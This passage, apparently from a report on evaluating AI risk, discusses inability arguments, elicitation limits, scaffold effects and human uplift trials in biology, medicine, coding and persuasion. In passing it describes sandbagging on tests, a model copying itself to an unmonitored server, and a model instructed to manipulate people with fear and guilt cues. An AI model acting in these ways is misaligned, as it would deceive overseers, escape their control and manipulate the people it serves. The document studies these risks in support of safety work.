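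A capability test can rule out only harms that require a rare ability. It can't rule out harm from phishing emails, which any competent writer can produce, or from wrong doses, which happen because a model lacks ability.

### Ability as a ceiling on risk

Suppose someone wants to cause an outbreak but lacks the laboratory skill, and the model behind the medical chatbot might make up for it. The chance that this person succeeds with the model's help is

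o × a × d

where o is the chance that the person gets to use the model and tries, a is the chance that the model then supplies the missing skill, and d is the chance that defences, such as checks by companies that sell DNA, fail to stop the attack. Each chance assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Whether the person can follow the model's advice is part of a, and takes trials with people to measure. All the numbers below are invented.

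| Ability (a) | Setting | Opportunity (o) | Defences fail (d) | Risk per would-be attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Hospital staff only, with monitoring | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 2 | Free download | 1 in 2 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Hospital staff only, with monitoring | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Free download | 1 in 2 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 50,000 |

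Releasing the capable model as a free download makes it 2,000 times as dangerous as it is in the hospital. The critics are right that a capability test can't detect this difference, because the model would get the same score in both cases. The ratio is the same for the weak model, but its risk as a free download is only 1 in 50,000. Since o and d can't be greater than one, the risk can't be greater than a. Even if both were one, meaning that the attacker was certain to get the model and every defence failed, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. A low value of a therefore limits the risk in every context, including contexts nobody has thought of.

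The acceptable value of a depends on the stakes. If an outbreak would cost $1 trillion, a risk of 1 in 50,000 is an expected loss of $20 million for each person who might try. Testing also can't easily show that a is as small as 1 in 10,000. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, a tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failures in a row.

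Testers can get around this by setting easier tasks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches how a developer could argue that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument starts with the least sophisticated abilities that could cause harm, such as helping a technical person who isn't a security expert perform like a cybersecurity apprentice. By this reasoning, a system that can't do that is unlikely to be dangerous in more demanding ways. Failing an easy task is therefore stronger evidence that a system lacks dangerous abilities than narrowly failing a hard one.

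### What the inference needs

Goemans and colleagues call this an inability argument, because it holds that an AI system is safe without any safeguards as it can't do the harmful thing. They consider it the simplest kind of safety argument, and wrote in 2024 that developers largely relied on it, sometimes only implicitly. *Safety Cases* (2024) contains a demanding version, in which the AI system has to be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer released it openly and removed every restriction. The argument needs four conditions:

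- Testers bring out the model's abilities at least as well as any adversary would.
- Their tasks cover every relevant route to the harm.
- No later tool, scaffold or training raises the model's ability beyond what they tested.
- Nobody makes up for what the model lacks by combining it with other AI systems or with human skills.

Goemans and colleagues write assumptions like these into the argument as "side-claims" so that reviewers can challenge them. For example, a developer might treat failure on a set of hacking puzzles as evidence that an AI system is poor at finding security flaws. The side-claim would be that the puzzles and testing conditions represent real attacks.

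The conditions are necessary because nobody can test a model completely by itself. A trained network only assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of a text. To get an answer, testers have to write a prompt and choose a rule for picking among the possibilities, and by then they have built a simple AI system. If they ask the same network to answer a sum immediately, then to work step by step, and then to use a calculator, they will probably get three different scores for arithmetic. The score that a developer reports for a model is roughly

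the highest score among the AI systems that testers built from the model

while the ceiling on risk depends on

the highest score among the AI systems that an attacker could build from it.

The critics are right that a model's ability partly depends on its surroundings. But testers can still estimate the most that anyone could get out of the model if they test it in enough different surroundings. Few published results include enough detail to judge whether testers did this. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about ability applies only to the configuration tested unless it comes with a description of how testers tried to elicit that ability.

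### Testers against attackers

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, examined the first condition closely in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They accepted that tests can in principle assess the risk of misuse, but only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time did not meet this requirement.

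Their best example concerns buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. Project Naptime later gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone relying on the first result would have badly underestimated the model's ability.

The jump from 71% to 100% also shows why testers should allow as many attempts as an attacker would make. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries can look harmless in a short test. If an attacker can run it 1,000 times and easily tell when it has worked, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

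Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, measured the effect of scaffolds under more controlled conditions by giving five models the same questions with three scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One scaffold had the model alternate between thinking and acting, another divided the work between a planner, a worker and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a full plan before starting. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst.

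That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The simplest scaffold had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the difference. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points, so the scaffold matters much more for some models than for others. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but on the harder questions Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the two weaker Anthropic models did. A developer therefore can't assume that elicitation will get easier as models improve. GAIA doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but there is no obvious reason long hacking tasks would be less sensitive to the scaffold.

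Evaluators have some advantages over attackers. They can use versions of a model that its developer hasn't trained to refuse, and can train the model on the dangerous task. *Safety Cases* makes this training part of the standard argument, so the model has to fail even after someone has tried to teach it the task. Such a failure is much better evidence that the model lacks the capability than a failure on ordinary prompts. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that the advantage lasts only while attackers can't do the same, and they can if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

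How good evaluators need to be also depends on who might attack. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably do better than amateurs but perhaps not better than a state. They add that a state may have little reason to put effort into a model that is no better than its own experts, unless the model makes attacks much cheaper or possible on a new scale. A test that finds no dangerous capability is therefore stronger evidence about what novices could do with the model than about what states could do.

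### Unforeseen routes, later changes and combinations

Testers can check only the routes they have thought of. Goemans and colleagues divide cyber risk into conventional attacks, which people understand from experience and can list, and novel attacks, which they may be unable to foresee. For novel attacks, they propose that developers watch for new threats after release and commit to revising the safety argument if one appears. They don't claim that a model is incapable of such attacks. They noted in 2024 that no earlier language model had led to a novel cyberattack, so the risk was then speculative.

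Barnett and Thiergart worry more about unforeseen routes because AI learns so differently from people. Their example is a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that human experts miss. This difference in learning weakens the method of testing the easiest abilities first, because failure on an easy task is less conclusive for a model than for a person. A student who fails basic chemistry can be assumed not to excel at advanced chemistry, but a model might fail a task that people find easy and still manage a harder one.

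Changes made after a test can also undermine its result. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker with a small computing budget could improve a hacking agent. Using a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, for eight hours and without outside help, they raised the agent's performance on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, by more than 40% relative to the baseline. For example, a gain of that size would take an agent from solving half the puzzles to solving at least 70%. Hacking particularly suits this kind of improvement because an attacker can often check whether an attempt worked and adjust the agent accordingly.

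A developer can allow for such gains by setting a margin, such as the 1% of the training budget in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Eight hours on one chip costs far less than 1% of a leading model's training budget. The margin is only useful if testers do the work or can estimate what it would achieve, and it can't account for techniques that nobody has invented. A developer can repeat the test every few months. If the result changes, it can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

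The fourth condition is the hardest to check. Shevlane and colleagues note that the riskiest scenarios combine several dangerous capabilities, and that an attacker can sometimes supply a missing capability or get it from hired workers or another AI system. Suppose an attack has three steps and the model can do two of them. It will fail every test of the whole attack, but it could still be dangerous if a specialised biology program can do the third.

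Testers can reduce the problem by scoring each step separately and asking what else could complete the steps the model fails, but they still have to guess what other companies will release. A finding that a model can't do a task may therefore be sound on the day of the test and later become outdated because of another company's product.

### When only the surroundings change

Two 2026 studies measured how much a model's results vary when only its surroundings change. Both used ordinary safety benchmarks, so neither measured a dangerous ability.

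Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses) and refusing the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first let the model reason and use simple tools, the second had another copy of the model criticise the answer, and the third, called "map-reduce", split the question into parts, gave each part to a separate copy and combined the results. Gringras analysed 60,112 answers.

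Models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time on average when asked directly, and two of the scaffolds barely changed this (75.1% with the tools and 75.0% with the critic). The map-reduce scaffold reduced it to 68.6%. The effects also differed widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce cut Claude Opus 4.6's share of independent answers from 49.0% to 32.2% but raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%.

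Some of the drop occurred because many of the questions were multiple choice, and when the scaffold split them up, most copies never received the answer options. On a sample of bias and truthfulness questions, putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Gringras does not describe the whole drop as a loss of safety. He also found that rewriting multiple-choice sycophancy questions as open questions raised the share of independent answers from 33.7% to 53.3%, but he scored the two formats differently, which may explain some of the gap. Another reason for caution is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. With Opus excluded, the map-reduce drop is 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

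*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using one model, GPT-5.3 Instant. Most benchmark studies use the API, which lets software send requests to the model. Most of the public uses the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI adds its own instructions and moderation. Encarnación and colleagues used 401 questions from two benchmarks, one on social bias (BBQ) and one on safety more generally (SafetyBench). They asked each question three times by each method, both with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses within a week.

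| Share of correct answers | API, no search | ChatGPT, no search | API, search | ChatGPT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The differences between the API and the website are small, and on BBQ they could be due to chance. Web search had a clearer effect, lowering accuracy in all four comparisons. The API lost nearly eight points on SafetyBench, which put the website ahead of it. Adding a tool can therefore make a model less accurate.

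On the website with search, the model also gave different answers to about 21% of the BBQ questions across the three attempts. It declined to answer only six times in the whole study, and usually answered the same question on another attempt. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if users can get past it by asking again. Their concern is reasonable, but six refusals are too few to show how reliable OpenAI's safeguards are.

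These results affect the two main kinds of test differently. Testers of dangerous capabilities can try many configurations and take the highest score, so it doesn't matter that web search made the model worse at SafetyBench, as long as they also tested it without search. Testers of tendencies can't do this, because good behavior in one configuration doesn't limit how badly the model will behave in another. If a company wants to know whether its chatbot flatters users, it has to test the configuration it sells, as the critics say.

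### What success and failure establish

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because a model that fails a test might have passed with better elicitation.

For assessing harm, a model's failure on a capability test is more useful than its success. A model that truly lacks an ability can't cause harm by using it, whereas success shows only that harm is possible. The reply to the critique therefore relies on failures, but a failure is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a success is that it has one.

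A model's failures on capability tests are still useful evidence under Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion. They accept that, for misuse, evaluators only need to find the abilities that people could bring out, not everything the model might be capable of. A model that fails easy tasks after a skilled team has trained it on them is unlikely to help a novice next month. Such a failure supports a limited claim about particular attackers over a particular period, which developers can renew with further tests.

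A capability test can rule out much less when the concern is that the AI itself will act against its developer's wishes. Evaluators then have to be better at bringing out the model's abilities than the model is at using them. The model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on the dangerous task may prevent this where people can supply examples of success. Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can't supply examples of abilities beyond their own, such as finding a type of security flaw that nobody has discovered.

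From 2025, developers could no longer dismiss some dangers by arguing that their models lacked the necessary capabilities. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all gone from claiming that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities to accepting that their most powerful models might have them. Once a developer can't show that a model has little or no dangerous capability, its case for safety has to depend on who can use the model and how well the defences work, so it has to answer the critics' questions.

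### Testing before there is a context

Even an uncertain test of the model can be useful, because some decisions come before anyone can study how people use it. The clearest case is releasing the weights, which a developer can't undo. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for such a release may need more foresight than one for a product the developer runs itself.

Developers also can't list every context in advance. Critics cite this as a reason not to rely on model tests, but it is equally a problem for any method that starts from a known setting, since nobody can analyse the hazards of a clinic that hasn't yet decided to buy the chatbot. But an ability the model lacks will be missing in that clinic too, subject to the four conditions.

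Some risk also exists before a model has outside users, because the developer's own staff may use it to write code or run experiments. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful model with harmful goals might get around a company's security and copy itself to an unmonitored server. Checking customers' identities would not prevent this. But the developer knows the context in which its staff use the model, since it can examine its own permissions, logs and procedures. Before release, it can therefore combine a capability test with the kind of analysis that safety engineers recommend.

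If training itself could be dangerous, a test of the finished model may come too late. Developers try to solve this by testing for weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. They rely on a safety margin, assuming that a model without these warning signs won't become dangerous before the next test.

Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a warning sign can fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than the developer expected, so that a model acquires both between one test and the next. More frequent testing would help with that. The two abilities may also appear at the same time, for instance because a better scaffold improves both, and then even frequent testing gives no warning.

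## Whether test scores predict what people do with a model

A model that scores well on a dangerous-capability evaluation may still be of little use to a person, who has to ask the right question, recognise a good answer and act on it. Since 2025 several research groups have measured how much these steps matter by giving people AI systems and recording what they achieve. This is evaluation at what Google DeepMind calls the human interaction layer.

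### How a trial with people works

A company that wants to know whether its medical chatbot helps people judge their symptoms might recruit 400 people, give each a written case, and randomly assign half to use the chatbot. The other half form the control arm, and the uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups. Random assignment matters because people who would choose to use a chatbot may be younger or better at looking things up, and might have done better even without it.

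The company then has to decide which tools the control arm may use. If participants in that arm get none, the chatbot will look more useful than it is, because most people would at least search the web. If they can use a search engine that puts an AI-written summary above its results, the trial will understate what AI adds, because they are using AI too.

The company also has to choose an outcome measure, and it should do so before the trial, because otherwise it could pick whichever result looks best. A quiz about illnesses is easy to mark, but whether people decide to call an ambulance when they should is much closer to what the company cares about. Finally, the trial has to be big enough. If 80 of the 200 control participants choose correctly and 90 of the 200 chatbot users do, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one trial in three.

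*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third arm in which the AI does the task alone. It also recommends that developers report uplift on harmful tasks as the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. In the chatbot trial, that ratio is 45% divided by 40%, or about 1.1. If the chatbot gets 90% of cases right alone, the third arm shows that people using it do far worse than it does. Without that arm, the company would see a small gain and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot needs more medical knowledge.

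### Patients and the right answer

Researchers at Oxford ran a very similar trial. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what condition might explain the symptoms and what the patient should do. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source it liked.

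When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Test scores can fail to predict what people do with a model partly because a model tested directly receives the whole scenario, while a participant has to decide which parts to type. Participants left out important details and did not always follow the model's correct suggestions. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients in place of the participants, but these didn't predict the failures either. This supports the doubts Weidinger and colleagues raised in 2023 about using AI to stand in for human participants.

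However, the participants were acting out a case. Someone who is really ill knows more about their symptoms than a participant can learn from a paragraph, and has more reason to keep asking questions. The models also date from 2024. Nobody acted on the advice, so the trial measured how well people understood their situation, not whether they came to harm.

Even a complete record of what a chatbot wrote may not be enough to tell whether its advice was safe. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and money. They recruited people with professional experience in those fields to write profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point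 scale, once for a generic user and once for the person in a profile.

For highly vulnerable clients, the average rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when o3 had access to the profile. For low-vulnerability clients, the rating stayed about the same on health and rose by up to a point on finance. A single score for a generic user therefore overstated safety for some people and slightly understated it for others.

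Kempermann and colleagues found that the problem shrank but did not disappear when users explained their circumstances. Adding up to five personal facts to each question raised the ratings of answers for highly vulnerable clients to almost 4, still about a point lower than when raters had no profile of the client. The facts users said they would be most likely to include were nearly the same as those the professionals ranked as most important.

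Nobody in this study used a chatbot, and Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts. A rater that has read a list of someone's problems may also be inclined to find danger. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but its direction is easy to believe, since a diet that suits most people can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

### Novices in a laboratory

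Leading models beat experts on some written tests of virology and laboratory procedure, which suggests that they could teach a novice skills useful for making a weapon. This fear is behind many developers' capability thresholds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help with hands-on biology, which tested that fear. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

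Hong and colleagues asked participants to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants got safety training and a statement of each goal, but no instructions for reaching it. Half of them, the control arm, could use the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The team had to block AI on the control arm's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search engines. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each came from.

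The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This is weak evidence that models don't help, because so few people in either arm finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each arm, four times as many as this trial had.

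After seeing these low numbers, they combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, that interval corresponds to between 15 and 52 succeeding with AI. It includes both a slight drop in success and an increase large enough to worry biosecurity officials.

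Other results point to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which required keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without, and they finished about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but one. A trial that counts only finished work would miss this progress, although partial progress is not enough to make a virus.

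The participants' records suggest why models with strong test scores helped so little. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing the errors. Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. About 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph to one. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less.

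Earlier trials mostly judged written work. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift ratio of 2.5 for Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's results for people drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. Hong's participants had the same model, along with others, and their estimated ratio was 1.4. The comparison is rough because the people, tasks and scoring all differed, but the outcome measure probably explains part of the gap. Somebody can write a correct plan without being able to keep a dish of cells alive. Results from the written trials also vary. Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one document and 1.5 in a later one, without giving the number of participants in either.

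Low success rates also make the ratio unreliable. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat this as a sign that the model makes a previously impossible task possible. But if 6.6% of novices can succeed without AI, a control group of ten will contain no successes about half the time. In that case, a single success in the AI group would trigger the most serious warning by chance.

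Trials with volunteers also have an elicitation problem. Barnett and Thiergart argued that testers must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as an attacker would, and paid students with four hours of training in using AI may not. A determined attacker could practise for longer and get help from others. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do.

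### Programmers with and without AI

People's expectations of a model can be as misleading as its test scores. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 programmers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers chose 246 real tasks from these projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. Most of the programmers using AI worked with Cursor Pro, a code editor, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

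Before starting, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer), yet afterwards the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The trial didn't compare these results with a benchmark score, so it is evidence about people's judgement of AI more than about tests. It does weaken the case for asking users how much a model helps them, which is cheaper than running a trial. METR (2026), which ran a survey of AI users that year, calls surveys a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence. It considers them flawed mainly because people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

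The finding applies to experts on familiar code with the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks AI probably sped these programmers up, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

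The control arm was the problem because, by late 2025, many programmers did not want to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they were withholding some tasks. One participant did none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

Participants can badly distort a trial's result by withholding tasks. Suppose AI saves a programmer 5% of the time on eight tasks and 60% on two others of the same length. The average saving is 16%, but if the programmer withholds the last two because doing them by hand would be miserable, the trial will measure only 5%. The first trial had a small version of this problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had not submitted tasks that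 felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis of the second trial, estimated a 20% speed-up after trying to correct for the missing tasks and people. It deliberately uses assumptions that favour a high figure and does not present 20% as a best guess. METR is now considering shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose. Trials of dangerous capabilities could face the same difficulty, since novices who have always used AI may be unwilling or unable to work without it.

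### Changing people's minds

In persuasion, by contrast, the AI did better than very capable people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a nonpolitical topic.

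The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they picked the topics.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, compared with control | Lead of the AI over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
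| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research, plus practice against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice of the topics | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

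In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The AI was probably more persuasive because it gave more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about the same message length and speed as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. This is strong evidence for the critics' view that the setting matters, since the researchers had changed only how the AI could reply. A messaging service that limited the length and pace of replies might remove much of the advantage. But the slowed AI was still as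 persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and a company can run it in thousands of conversations at once.

The effects were also much smaller months later. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also couldn't detect any lasting effect on donations. The participants had agreed to long, paid conversations with strangers, which few voters would do. A campaign that talked to people repeatedly might have a more lasting effect, but the study did not test that.

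Hackenburg and colleagues did not compare their experimental results with the models' scores on a separate persuasion test, so their study can't show whether such scores would have predicted the results. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closer to this comparison in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They studied manipulation, meaning persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, by testing Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India on public policy, investments and health supplements.

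In one arm, the researchers told the model to promote a particular choice using manipulative cues such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. In a second arm, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive. People in the control arm read cards with one-sided arguments. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue in the first arm and 8.8% in the second. But the model changed people's opinions and willingness to sign a petition by similar amounts in both arms, and by more than the cards did.

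A tester who counted cues would have correctly rated the second version as much less manipulative, but could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it was also less effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with smaller changes of mind. These correlations can't show that the cues put people off, since a model may have appealed to guilt because a conversation was already going badly. In investments and health, the version told to manipulate did change more minds on some measures, so the mismatch between cues and results is not universal.

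The results also varied between settings. The AI had the most influence on investments and the least on health, and people in India responded differently from people in Britain and America on most measures. Some of the variation may come from the control arm, where the health cards contained invented reviews by other users. These cards were unusually persuasive, which made the AI look weaker by comparison.

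### What the trials mean for the two forms of the critique

Test scores most clearly overstated what people achieved with a model in medicine and laboratory work, where people had to do something difficult before or after the model answered, such as describing an illness well, spotting a wrong DNA sequence or keeping cells alive. In the persuasion experiments, participants only had to read and reply. This difference would explain the results, though a few experiments with different models and tasks can't establish a rule. If this explanation is right, the gap between scores and results should shrink as AI agents do more of the work themselves, because there will be fewer steps for a person to get wrong.

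Evidence that scores understate results is weaker, and consists mainly of the cue counts at Google DeepMind and the slightly harsh ratings of financial advice for less vulnerable people. The persuasion study shows that a model's ability can exceed that of experts, which is a reason to test for it, but the study doesn't show that existing tests missed it.

The trials support the weak form of the critique. A company that released the medical chatbot because its model identified 94.9% of conditions would have badly misjudged how well patients would do with it, and further testing of the model alone would not have corrected the mistake.

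The stronger claim, that model tests measure the wrong thing, fits the evidence less well. Anthropic's trials with written biology tasks suggest that more capable models give people more help. On a task about reconstructing a virus, the uplift ratio was 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. For plans to acquire weapons, it was 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. Capability tests would probably have ranked the models in the same order. Anthropic ran these trials itself and published few details, so they are only moderate evidence.

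The trials don't test the argument that a model can't cause harm through an ability it lacks, because the researchers always chose models that were already good at the task or at written tests of it. Nobody has taken a model that failed an easy, well-elicited test and checked whether people could still do the dangerous task with its help. If they could, because their own skills made up for what the model lacked, that would be much better evidence for the strong form of the critique than these trials provide.

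### Old models and harmless substitutes

Trials take so long that the models tested are usually out of date when the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. They gave participants new models as these came out, but GPT-5 arrived with about two weeks of the trial left and Claude Opus 4.1 with less than one week. The participant who wrote about METR's first trial thought it would be a mistake to cite its result three months later.

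The delay is more dangerous when a trial finds that a model gives no help, because that finding may not hold for the next release. If a trial finds that a model gives substantial help, a more capable successor will probably help at least as much.

Researchers also can't ethically give volunteers advice intended to injure them or ask them to make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus, Akbulut and colleagues invented the supplements and investment funds, and the donations in the Oxford study were at most £1. People might behave differently with real danger or large sums at stake.

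Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with how far each participant's opinion moved could help someone train a more persuasive model. So other researchers can check the statistics but not most of the conversations behind them.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether a safe task can stand in for a dangerous one. Experts would describe each task by features such as the knowledge, time and materials it requires, and software would calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then run trials on many pairs of safe tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be before results on one predict results on the other. The worked example in their paper uses invented numbers. The method is sensible, but it assumes that the pattern found among safe tasks also holds for dangerous ones, which nobody can test.

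They also suggest a way around the delay. After enough trials, researchers could fit a formula that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores. A developer would apply the formula to each new model and run another trial only if the prediction crossed a set limit. Benchmarks would remain useful only to the extent that trials had shown what they predict. There is currently too little data to fit such a formula. Four of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed reported no uplift figure.

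The persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests what a good predictor might look like. They used software to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average count explained 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Rismani and colleagues found no research in their collection that traced a technical measure to a harm that users experienced. The claim count at least connects a measurable feature of the text to an effect on the reader.

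A developer could count the claims a new model makes before anyone outside the company talks to it. But the evidence linking the number of claims to persuasiveness comes from the same experiments that suggested the link. Those experiments consisted of single conversations with strangers, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information. A companion chatbot that won a person's trust over several months might make very few factual claims and still be highly persuasive.

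## Effects on society, and who decides which are tested

Trials with volunteers measure how an AI system affects its users. They rarely reveal its systemic impacts, such as changes in a labour market or in the public's trust in news. Weidinger and colleagues found few evaluations of such impacts in their 2023 survey, and they point out that some harms are too small to detect in individual conversations but become obvious across a whole society.

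### Small changes and shared errors

Suppose the medical chatbot lowers the share of people who see a doctor about a worrying symptom from 50% to 49%. If 50 million people a year ask it about such symptoms, doctors get 500,000 fewer visits. If one in 200 of those missed visits would have caught a serious illness, 2,500 people go undiagnosed.

Every answer could still have been accurate and have advised users to see a doctor if the symptom lasted. One user in every hundred acted differently because of the answers, and nobody could identify that user from the transcripts. A randomized trial would need about 39,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

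Harm can also come from many organizations relying on the same model. Suppose ten employers each screen job applications with software that wrongly rejects 5% of qualified people. If the ten programs make unrelated mistakes, almost no qualified applicant is rejected by all of them. If all ten employers use the same model and it wrongly rejects the same people each time, 5% of qualified applicants can't get an interview with any of them.

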